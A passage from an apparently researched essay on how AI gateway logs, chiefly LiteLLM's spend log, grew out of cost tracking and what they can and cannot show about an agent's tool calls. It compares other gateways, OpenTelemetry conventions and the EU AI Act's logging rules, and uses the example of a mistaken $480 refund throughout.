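| Attribution | `organization_id`, `requester_ip_address` |

None of these holds a price or a token count, so the developers clearly wanted the table for more than billing. But they kept adding to the same table, and the comment above it still gives its purpose as viewing the spending, model and key for each request.

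### Stored prompts and responses

LiteLLM removed the text of requests from its spend log in January 2024. About a year later, a code change titled *UI* restored columns for messages and responses and added a web page where administrators could look through the log. The only reason LiteLLM's release notes give for storing the text is that administrators could now read it there. If an administrator hadn't turned on text storage, the first version of the page listed no requests, even though the database had a row for each one.

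Within months the code changed again, and by April 2025 LiteLLM's function for filling the `messages` column always returned an empty value. The gateway instead copied the request body, which includes the messages, into the row's general `metadata` field and truncated any piece of text after 1,000 characters. Suppose the online shop's instructions to its agent run to 6,000 characters, and a rule that large refunds need approval comes near the end. The log would contain the first 1,000 characters and a note that 5,000 were missing, so an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent had received the rule. The gateway didn't apply this limit to the model's response, which contains the tool call. The 2026 schema stores the request body in a separate column, `proxy_server_request`.

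Storing text is still off by default. To turn it on, administrators originally had to edit a configuration file and restart the gateway. LiteLLM's *UI Spend Log Settings* calls this a pain point, especially for companies that run the gateway in the cloud, and explains how to use a switch in the web interface instead. The switch affects only later requests, so a shop that turns it on after hearing about a bad refund won't have the text of that refund.

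Where the settings conflict, LiteLLM leaves the text out. According to LiteLLM's current guide, the gateway stores the text of a request only if

gateway setting is on, and the key hasn't opted out, and its team hasn't opted out.

A key can't opt back in if its team has opted out, and an application can't turn storage on from inside a request. The gateway also masks text that looks like a known kind of secret key. These are sensible protections for customers, but an investigator has to know the settings of the gateway, the team and the key at the time of the request. Without them, the investigator can't tell whether a column is empty because the administrator turned storage off for everyone or only for the team whose agent went wrong.

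### Status, sessions and agents

LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* describes the record that the gateway assembles for each request and passes to logging tools. The new `status` column can be "success" or "failure", and for a model request "success" means that the request to the model's API completed. The column is easy to misread because, like a provider's success code, it does not record the outcome of the refund.

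Sessions connect the rows of one agent run. In the release notes *v1.67.4-stable*, dated 26 April 2025 (LiteLLM, 2025), Dholakia and Jaffer announced a view that groups several requests into a session. A session number would link the three rows of the shop's refund even if other customers were using the same key at the same time. But the application has to supply the number, and the session field in the record that LiteLLM passes to other logging tools stays empty unless an administrator turns on a separate setting.

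LiteLLM identifies agents much as it identifies teams. Its 2026 schema has a table of agents, each with a name, a running total of spending, and limits on requests and tokens. An administrator can assign a virtual key to an agent, and a separate table records each agent's daily spending. The company has described cost as only part of the purpose, giving the example of a finance agent that serves several business units. The organisation needs to know who started each request, which models and tools that person may use, and whose budget to charge.

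One identity can serve all three needs, but most of the identity fields in LiteLLM's record still come from the virtual key. They include the key's owner, team, project and organisation. Since version 1.109.0, the spend log has also stored the owner's email address, which an investigator could mistake for the address of the person who made the refund.

### When tool calls pass through the gateway

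The shop's application ran the refund function itself, outside the gateway. This changes if the shop offers the function through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and sends the MCP traffic through its gateway. LiteLLM first made this possible in version 1.65.0, in spring 2025. LiteLLM's *Using your MCP* explains how the gateway can run tools itself:

1. The gateway fetches the list of tools from the MCP server and converts their definitions to OpenAI's format.
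2. It sends the definitions to the model with the user's message, and the model chooses a tool.
3. The gateway reads the arguments from the model's response, calls the MCP server and collects the result.
4. It sends the result to the model, which writes the final response.

The third step used to take place entirely inside the application. A gateway that carries out this step has direct evidence that it called the refund function, how many times, and with which arguments. But the MCP server communicates with the payment processor, so the gateway receives only the server's report of the payment.

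LiteLLM put tool calls in the cost table. The `mcp_namespaced_tool_name` column combines the names of the MCP server and the tool. Around July 2025, LiteLLM added prices for individual tools in *v1.74.3-stable* so that administrators could attribute the cost of tool calls to keys and teams. A few releases later, *v1.74.15-stable* listed a fix to the tool-name column under the heading "MCP Spend Tracking".

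A tool's price can be very different from the amount of money the tool moves. An example from LiteLLM charges 5 cents for each email an agent sends. If the shop charged its support team 5 cents for each use of the refund tool, the row for the $480 refund would show spending of $0.05, the same as the row for a correct $48 refund. The daily totals also include the tool's name, so a manager could see that the agent had used the refund tool 40 times on Tuesday at a cost of $2, but not how much the shop had paid out.

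The amount can appear less prominently, in the spend row's `metadata`. The gateway stores a small record of each MCP call there, and LiteLLM's specification requires that record to include the tool's name and arguments. The April 2025 code stored it without checking whether the administrator had turned on text storage. The current guide says that opting out empties the request and response columns, but it doesn't mention the tool record, so the gateway may still store the record regardless of the setting. The shop's log could then contain the $480 even if someone had deliberately kept customers' messages out of it. That would help an investigator but might surprise whoever chose the setting.

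Administrators can also easily lose the arguments by accident. A list of model prices and features takes up about 7 kilobytes in every row's `metadata`, so LiteLLM lets administrators specify which parts of the field to leave out or which to keep. The guide's example of specifying what to keep includes only the key's name, the usage and a cost breakdown, so it would drop the tool record. An administrator who copied this example to save space would remove the refund's arguments without changing any setting about prompts or tools.

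Unlike a tool call's arguments, its result is an optional field in the record, and an organisation has to add its own logging code to fill it in. LiteLLM also lets organisations run code after each tool call, either to calculate a variable price or to change the result before the user receives it. If the shop used such code to shorten the payment server's answers, it would have to make clear in its log whether each answer was the original or the shortened version.

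Two further tables make tool use easier to search. One lists which tools appear in which spend-log rows, so that an administrator can find the latest requests involving a given tool. It allows one entry for each combination of request and tool, so two refunds proposed in a single response would produce one entry. The other is a register of every tool the gateway has encountered. It contains a count, the time of latest use and the key that first used the tool, but no arguments or results. The gateway fills the register from models' responses, so the count can include calls that a model proposed but the application refused to run. The count can therefore differ from the number of payments even when nothing has gone wrong.

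In early 2026, LiteLLM version 1.81.6 introduced a redesigned log page that shows tool calls in a structured form. The release notes said the page was for debugging and monitoring agents in production, which had little to do with cost. The page makes stored data much easier to read, but the release did not change the default for storing it.

### Separate records for tool calls

Other gateways gave tool calls their own records. Databricks writes a span, a timed record of one operation, for each MCP call, with fields for the MCP method, the tool's name and the arguments. Cloudflare keeps separate logs for its MCP portal, through which employees reach an organisation's MCP servers. Each entry can include the tool's name, the user's email address, the session, the server, the response time and whether the request succeeded. Because users sign in to the portal, the email address is better evidence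 of who used the tool than the name of a shared key's owner. Here too, a request logged as successful may include a tool error, because MCP allows a server to return a tool's error message as a valid response.

Cost is still among Portkey's reasons for including identity information in its separate MCP logs. The company lists usage tracking for each user, cost allocation for each team, charging departments for what they use, and compliance audits. Its gateway can also forward the user's identity to the MCP server, which can then include it in its own log. An investigator could then use the payment server's log to identify the person whose request led to the refund, without having to match the two logs by time alone.

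*Content Logging*, from the documentation for Bifrost, another gateway, separates the two uses of a log unusually clearly. Budgets and dashboards need only metadata such as the model, token counts, cost and status, while debugging and compliance need the prompts, responses and tool traffic. An administrator can keep the first kind without the second, and has to choose separately for each place Bifrost sends its logs. The record of the same refund could therefore be complete in one database and lack the arguments in another. Cloudflare's *Logging*, updated in November 2026, also says that a model request's log can include prompts, responses, tokens and costs, and that the logs are for monitoring and troubleshooting.

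Vendors sometimes promise more than this. LiteLLM's *What Is an MCP Gateway?*, a marketing page, lists logging every tool call, with the agent's identity, inputs and outputs, as a core capability of MCP gateways, and calls the result a "complete, immutable audit trail". LiteLLM's spend table doesn't fit that description. Recording a tool's output is optional, administrators can have the gateway delete old rows, and no hashes link one entry to the next. A company could get closer by adding code to store the outputs and exporting the log to storage that nobody can overwrite.

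### The audit log for administrators

LiteLLM's audit log covered only changes to teams and virtual keys, according to its early documentation. It now also covers changes to users and models, according to LiteLLM's *Audit Logs*. Each entry records who created, changed or deleted something, when, with which key, and the values before and after. In the documentation's example, dated June 2024, an administrator raises a team's maximum budget from $0 to $2,000.

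Such an entry contains most of the information AU-3 requires, along with the old and new values, which AU-3 doesn't require. The developers could evidently design a detailed record of an action that took place inside the gateway. But the log covers only administrators' changes, not agents' actions. The documented list also omits MCP servers, so even changes to the refund tool's settings may leave no entry.

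A caller could send a header naming the person for whom it was making a change, and the gateway recorded that name in the audit log. This helped companies whose own administration software managed the gateway for many people. But before version 1.84.0 the gateway accepted the header from any caller, so anyone able to make a change could attribute it to a colleague. Now an administrator must first permit the key or its team to use the header. Otherwise, the log names the key's owner.

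The audit log is on by default only for customers with an enterprise licence. In March 2026 yuneng-jiang (2026) proposed *Add Audit Log Export to External Callbacks*, pointing out that organisations could already export spend logs but could not send audit logs to security monitoring software. LiteLLM's developers merged the change later that month.

### OpenTelemetry's shared format

A company that uses several gateways and agent frameworks may find that each records the same fact under a different name. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, has been working on shared names for generative AI. An application can record a whole agent run as a trace, with spans for the model requests and tool calls. Software inside the application can record a span when a tool runs, so the trace can include the part of the shop's original refund that never passed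 through the gateway.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns each field a requirement level. Input and output token counts are "Recommended", so software should normally record them if it can. The messages sent to the model are "Opt-In", so software should record them only if someone has asked for them. In OpenTelemetry's example, those messages include an earlier tool call with its arguments. The arguments and results fields on a tool's own span are also opt-in. An earlier version of the conventions explains this caution by saying that user input and model output may be sensitive and verbose.

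With the defaults, a trace of the shop's refund might therefore show a model request with 2,400 input and 120 output tokens, a three-second span named after the refund tool, and then another model request. This is better than LiteLLM's first spend log, because the tool's span shows that the function ran. But a correct refund of $48 would produce much the same trace because, like Unix process accounting, the default trace records what ran but not what it did.

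The tool fields arrived recently, according to Greptime's (2026) history of the conventions. Version 1.38 added details of tool definitions and calls, 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and 1.41 required a tool's name in the name of its span. Version 1.37 had already changed how software records conversations, because recording each message as a separate event had made long conversations hard to search. The conventions also kept expanding the usage data, adding fields for cached tokens in version 1.40 and for reasoning tokens in 1.41.

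OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. The conventions are still in development, and software that follows version 1.36 or earlier should not switch to a newer version by default. Two products that support OpenTelemetry can therefore record the provider's name in different fields, one in `gen_ai.system` and the other in `gen_ai.provider.name`. An investigator who searches only one field may miss the requests that use the other.

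### OpenAI's new identifiers

OpenAI's identification of the customer behind a request also became more precise in 2025. Applications had long been able to send OpenAI a label in a field named `user`, which OpenAI used both to detect abuse and to direct similar requests to the same servers, where it could reuse cached text. A user's identity is a poor guide for directing requests, because two customers of the online shop may send almost the same text when the shop puts the same long instructions before both their messages.

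OpenAI replaced the `user` field with two new ones, `prompt_cache_key` and `safety_identifier`, according to the developer forum discussion *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*. ExOpenAI, a software library that reproduces OpenAI's definitions, says the first helps OpenAI reuse cached work for similar requests and the second helps it detect people who may be violating its policies. OpenAI's current guide describes `user` as deprecated.

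An investigator won't find a customer's name in either new field. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* advises developers to hash a username or email address, which turns it into a string of characters that doesn't directly reveal the person. The shop could still find customer 3107 by hashing that customer's email address the same way and searching for the result. If a visitor hasn't logged in, OpenAI suggests using a session number, which may never lead to a person. The shop could also use one cache key for all its customers, in which case grouping requests by that key wouldn't help identify who sent them.

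The change can also affect a gateway's own reports. LiteLLM's spend log originally took its customer label from the `user` field. A gateway that still read only that field would leave its customer column blank once an application moved to the new fields. Vercel's gateway, among others, accepts the safety identifier as a separate setting.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but the requirement does not yet apply. The logs will have to cover events relevant to identifying situations in which a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and to helping the organisations that use it monitor its operation.

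The Act's high-risk systems fall into two main groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, deciding access to education and assessing creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices. An agent that refunds kettles is probably in neither group. If the shop also let the agent decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that system could well be high-risk, whether or not its requests went through a gateway.

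The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 and was in force by the end of July. The new date for Annex I systems is August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 12 was among the duties that the original proposal would postpone, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the final delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 12 is in section 2, so the delay applies to it.

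Even when it applies, Article 12 will leave most of a log's contents unspecified. It sets minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The last item is close to what the shop would need to know about an approval, but for other kinds of system the article doesn't specifically mention tool arguments, results or the person who authorised an action. A provider could argue that traceability requires all of these, and a regulator might agree.

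The Act is more specific about how long to keep logs, generally requiring providers and users of high-risk systems to keep those under their control for at least six months. LiteLLM's guide uses seven days as its example retention period for the spend log. That may be enough for a team that exports its monthly costs elsewhere, but a company that relied on the spend log to comply with the Act would need a much longer period.

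### What current records show about the refund

Current gateway records can show what the agent refunded, which was the first of the shop's three questions, if the administrator chose suitable settings beforehand. If the application still runs the refund function itself, the model's response shows whether it wrote $48 or $480, but the gateway must have stored that response, and neither the support team nor its key can have opted out. If the refund goes through LiteLLM as an MCP call, the amount should be in the tool record, unless the administrator has removed that record from `metadata`. In either case, the refund function has to take the amount as an argument, and the shop must not have deleted the row.

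It is harder to tell whether the refund went through. An MCP gateway can record the server's response, but in LiteLLM the shop has to add code to save it in the tool record. If the application runs the function, a stored copy of the next model request may include the application's report of the result.

No combination of the settings described here shows who authorised the $480. The log can record the agent, the key's owner and the customer, and a portal with individual logins can identify the person using the tool, but LiteLLM's spend log has no column for a manager's approval. As in 2024, the shop's application could at most attach an approval number as a tag.

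## Whether the billing origin caused the gaps

One possible explanation for these gaps is that the logs began as a way to track costs. Developers would have first recorded what they needed to charge teams and limit their usage, and later attached other features to those records. They would have left out arguments, outcomes and acting principals, or made them optional, because billing didn't use them.

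It is hard to establish that the billing origin caused the gaps. A log first designed to track costs may lack a refund's amount for some other reason. If developers left the amount out to protect customers' privacy, for example, a gateway built for debugging might well have left it out too. If the billing explanation is right, the database should make billing fields compulsory and the rest optional. Products that began with cost tracking should store less text than products that began with debugging. And when tool calls arrived, developers should have added them to the cost records. Most of the evidence comes from LiteLLM, which published its schemas and code changes, so some of the pattern may be peculiar to one company.

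### Compulsory and optional fields

Ten of the 32 columns in LiteLLM's spend log of March 2026 can't be empty: the request's identifier and type, the key, the cost, three token counts, the start and end times, and the model. The columns that can be empty include the text, status, session, tool and agent, which is roughly what the billing explanation predicts. But they also include the key's owner, the team, the organisation and the customer, which a company uses to divide up its costs.

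The rule that certain fields can't be empty also doesn't force the software to record a cost or a key. If the software leaves them out, the database fills in zero for the cost and a blank for the key. The software only has to supply the identifier, the type of request and the two times, which aren't enough to bill anyone.

The table's history fits the prediction less well. When LiteLLM first merged the table in January 2024, no column could be empty, so the messages and the response were required just as the cost was. The working draft had included this text before it had a column for the key. The release note, as copied by NewReleases, also advertised messages and responses as part of the new table.

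A newer setting supports the same conclusion. Administrators can choose which parts of a row's `metadata` to store, but LiteLLM always stores the request's status and a reference to an object in cold storage (cheap storage for seldom-read data). The cost breakdown is optional. LiteLLM also has an error table with 11 compulsory columns, none of which records cost. The comment above that table describes it as showing the spending, model and key for each request, but the table has no column for spending or keys. Someone evidently copied the comment from the spend log, so it is weak evidence of what either table was for.

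The January 2024 code is stronger evidence for the billing explanation than any list of columns. The gateway wrote each row inside its cost-tracking function, which calculated the cost of a response, added it to the user's and key's totals, and then inserted the row. If the calculation raised an error, LiteLLM wrote a debugging message but didn't update the totals or insert the row. A pricing error could therefore leave the shop with no record of what its agent had proposed. Neither privacy nor storage can explain that loss, which was possible because the developers had made logging depend on the cost calculation.

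### Products that began with debugging

Products that began as debugging tools stored more text at first. Helicone kept prompts and responses as part of its basic service, and Langfuse recorded tool use from inside the application. LiteLLM's first cost log contained none of this, and MLflow's gateway, which began with credential management, at first had no usage reports.

This evidence covers only a handful of products, and LiteLLM had not overlooked the text, since its proxy gained the ability to send requests and responses to Helicone before it could assign costs to projects. Its own cost log may have recorded so little partly because customers who wanted the text could already store it elsewhere, although that is an inference. LiteLLM can still separate the records this way. If an administrator turns off text storage for one key, LiteLLM leaves the text out of the spend log but still sends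 it to other logging tools. An investigator who finds an empty text column should therefore ask what else the organisation had connected to its gateway.

OpenTelemetry's conventions are a better test, because they were designed for monitoring software rather than for billing. They still recommend recording token counts and make a tool's arguments and results opt-in. People who monitor AI software also care about costs, which may explain the token counts but not why arguments are opt-in. The reason for caution given in an earlier version was that the text may be sensitive and long. The Orange Book's audit requirements didn't include arguments either. Since a log can leave out arguments without having a billing origin, we can't conclude that LiteLLM's log leaves them out because of its own billing origin.

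### Tool calls in the cost records

LiteLLM added tool calls to its cost records, as expected under the billing explanation, and its index of tool use points to the same rows. It did the same with guardrails, automatic checks that can block or flag a request, and built an index of which checks ran on which spend-log rows. LiteLLM first put the page for reading the log in a menu called "Extras", next to caching and budgets, according to the code change that introduced the page. Databricks, Cloudflare and Portkey kept separate records of tool calls, so LiteLLM could have done so too.

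Attaching a tool call to a cost row makes the tool record depend on decisions about the cost record, although it doesn't remove anything by itself, since the row's `metadata` has room for the arguments. LiteLLM lets administrators cap the size of the spend log, and when the gateway deletes the oldest rows to stay under the cap, it also deletes their entries in the tool index. An administrator might also turn off the spend log because daily totals are enough for the accounts. The totals would still include the names of tools that agents used through the gateway, but the database would no longer receive the arguments.

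In one documented case, this kind of dependence did lose information. According to LiteLLM's release notes *v1 97 0*, the gateway's usage page had been counting successful and failed requests from the spend log. Whenever spend logging was off or the database was unavailable, the counts dropped to zero, even if the gateway was still busy. The developers moved the counts to a separate table, which also allowed them to chart requests by endpoint, something the spend log could not have supported. This fits the billing explanation, because the counts were lost through their dependence on a cost record and not through a decision to stop counting requests.

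### Reasons the developers gave

When LiteLLM's developers have explained why they leave something out of the logs, they have cited privacy or load. LiteLLM's logging guide describes removing message text as useful for privacy and compliance, and notes that the gateway still tracks spending. LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features* describes an option to switch off all logging for a team, and gives its purpose as compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The developers also advise administrators to store prompts only when they need the history, because storing them increases the gateway's memory use.

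Load also influenced what the developers added. *Add Daily User Spend Aggregate view* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2025) introduced daily totals for each user so that the usage page would still work with more than a million rows in the log. This gives some support to the billing explanation, because when the log became too big to search quickly, the developers built a summary of spending.

The developers' reasons for putting text back had little to do with cost. Storing the text lets administrators read it and, according to LiteLLM's *v1.59.8 stable*, "enables easier abuse detection". The same document also lists a feature that shows the country a request came from. So by early 2025 the developers saw the spend log as a way to find misuse, but they left text storage off by default.

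The removal of text in January 2024 matters most here, but the developers gave no reason for it. LiteLLM version 1.18.12 added an endpoint for fetching the whole spend log, and its sample output was the row that exposed both a conversation and a virtual key. Version 1.19.0, released within days, let callers fetch the log by key and stopped storing messages and responses. Perhaps the developers removed the text when they saw how easily people could now read it. But this is an inference from the timing, and the list of changes doesn't mention the headers that contained the key, which were the most dangerous part of the sample. Version 1.19.0 also added a page for viewing each user's spending, so the developers may just have been trimming the table to what the cost reports used.

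Developers explain why they removed something or why a setting is off, but they seldom explain why they never added a column for something like a manager's approval, usually because the question didn't come up. LiteLLM's stated reasons are therefore good evidence about why arguments are missing, since the log once contained them, but almost no evidence about why it never had columns for a refund's outcome or who authorised it.

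### Other explanations

Five other explanations could account for some or all of the gaps:

| Explanation | Gaps it could explain | Evidence that would favour it over billing |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and confidentiality | Arguments, and the text of tool results | Gateways keep short, harmless facts even if nobody bills for them |
| Storage and database load | Arguments, and the text of tool results | Gateways drop large fields and keep small ones, whatever their use |
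| The gateway can't see tools run | Outcomes and approvals | The gaps close once tool traffic passes through the gateway |
| Few agents in 2023 | Tool names, arguments and agents' identities | New fields appear as agents spread, with no change in billing |
| Little demand from customers | All three | Developers add audit fields soon after customers ask for them |

Logging more fields creates more places where a password or a customer's address can end up. LiteLLM's *guardrail logging secret exposure incident* describes a problem from March 2026 in which the gateway copied full requests, including headers, into spend logs and traces if an organisation's own guardrail code returned them instead of a short verdict. Privacy is a good reason to leave out a refund's arguments, but not the tool's name, because a name like `issue_refund` reveals nothing about the customer. When LiteLLM removed the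 messages in January 2024, it could have kept the name of any function the model called but didn't.

The tool's name is also only a few bytes long, so storage doesn't explain its absence either. The developers had good reason to worry about storing whole conversations, since even without them LiteLLM turned off usage tracking in its interface once the log passed a million rows. But they didn't save space consistently. By default, LiteLLM copies a 7-kilobyte price-list entry into every row, and nothing reads it. That entry takes about 200 times as much space as the arguments of a refund, an order number and an amount, which might take 33 bytes. At 1,000 requests a second, the entries add up to 7 megabytes a second before compression. They would fill 200 gigabytes, the disk size LiteLLM suggests starting with at that rate, in about eight hours.

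The gateway's position best explains why the log lacks the outcome of the refund. In 2023 the application ran the refund function itself, so the gateway had no direct evidence of the payment to log, whatever columns the log had. The gap has only partly closed since LiteLLM began to carry tool traffic. The record of a tool call must include the arguments, but the result is still optional. Because the result now passes through the gateway, the gateway's position no longer explains its absence from a record.

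The gateway also doesn't need to record everything for an investigator to trace a payment to the request that led to it. LiteLLM returns an identifier with each response, in the same headers as the cost. If the shop's application saved that identifier with the payment, the investigator could use it to look up the request.

Approvals also usually happen outside the gateway, but LiteLLM has a trial feature that lets team members request access to a model. Its table stores the person's justification and whether the request is pending, approved or disapproved, but not who made the decision. The gateway handles these requests itself, and they have nothing to do with token costs, so neither the gateway's position nor its billing origin explains the omission, which looks more like an ordinary oversight.

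Agents were rare in 2023, which explains why the columns for sessions, agents and tools were added later. They appeared as agents spread, even though providers still charged by the token. But the proxy already accepted function definitions in August 2023, so its developers knew about tool calls. The early table also had no column for failure, although model requests failed long before there were agents.

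Only some of the new agent features involve cost control. If the spread of agents were the full explanation, they might all have had little to do with it. The table of agents includes spending totals, but LiteLLM's register of tools contains no costs. The register lets administrators mark a tool's input as trusted, untrusted or blocked, which is a security feature.

The explanation that the gaps reflect what customers wanted is the hardest to test, because it could account for any gap and most customers' requests are private. Some customers did want audit records. LiteLLM has sold a log of administrators' changes as an enterprise feature since at least 2024, and its release notes *v1 99 0* announced that the log would now be on by default for enterprise licences. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that buyers asked who had changed the gateway's settings before they asked what an agent had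 done. Evidence that the developers had turned down old requests for a log of agents' actions would count against this explanation.

The arguments are probably missing mainly because of privacy and load, which gave the developers reasons to remove the text. The billing origin made the removal easy, since every total and budget still worked without the text. Billing also explains why the early log didn't record failed model requests, while refunds were missing because of the gateway's position.

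The case that billing caused a gap is strongest for the acting principal, the person or agent that made the call. The first version of LiteLLM's log had only two identity columns, for the key and the user, and the code that wrote each row also added the cost to their spending totals. For a cost report, who owns a key matters more than who used it. But services unrelated to token billing also often log an agent's call as if the user had made it, so a gateway with a different origin might have had the same gap.

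### A defence of spend logs

It is a little unfair to fault LiteLLM's spend log for these gaps. LiteLLM built the log to show which keys, users and models the costs came from, which doesn't require knowing the size of a refund. Apart from its early errors, the log was adequate for that purpose.

Exact cost attribution can also reveal misuse, as the 75-cent discrepancy did at Berkeley. The shop's three requests for the kettle cost $0.02835. If its agent handles 200 such conversations a day, charges on the support team's key should total about $5.67 a day. A thief who used the key for another 10,000 conversations would add $283.50, and anyone who checked the daily total would notice. They could find the key, the hours of use and the model without reading any customer messages.

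The log is useful here partly because it contains so little. When an administrator turns off text storage for a key, LiteLLM still writes a row with the cost, tokens and identity. LiteLLM also copies deleted keys to a table that preserves their owner and spending and can record who deleted them, so deleting a key doesn't hide its use. Security teams can also collect these records. Elastic's *LiteLLM Integration* describes how to bring LiteLLM's spend and audit logs into Elastic, a widely used system for searching logs.

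But an alarm based on cost works only if the misuse changes the amount of text a model processes. Suppose the agent makes the kettle mistake in all 200 of the day's conversations, refunding $480 each time instead of $48. The shop loses 200 × $432 = $86,400, and the support team's key still costs about $5.67. If the refunds went through the gateway as tool calls, the daily totals would show 200 uses of the refund tool, the same as on any other day.
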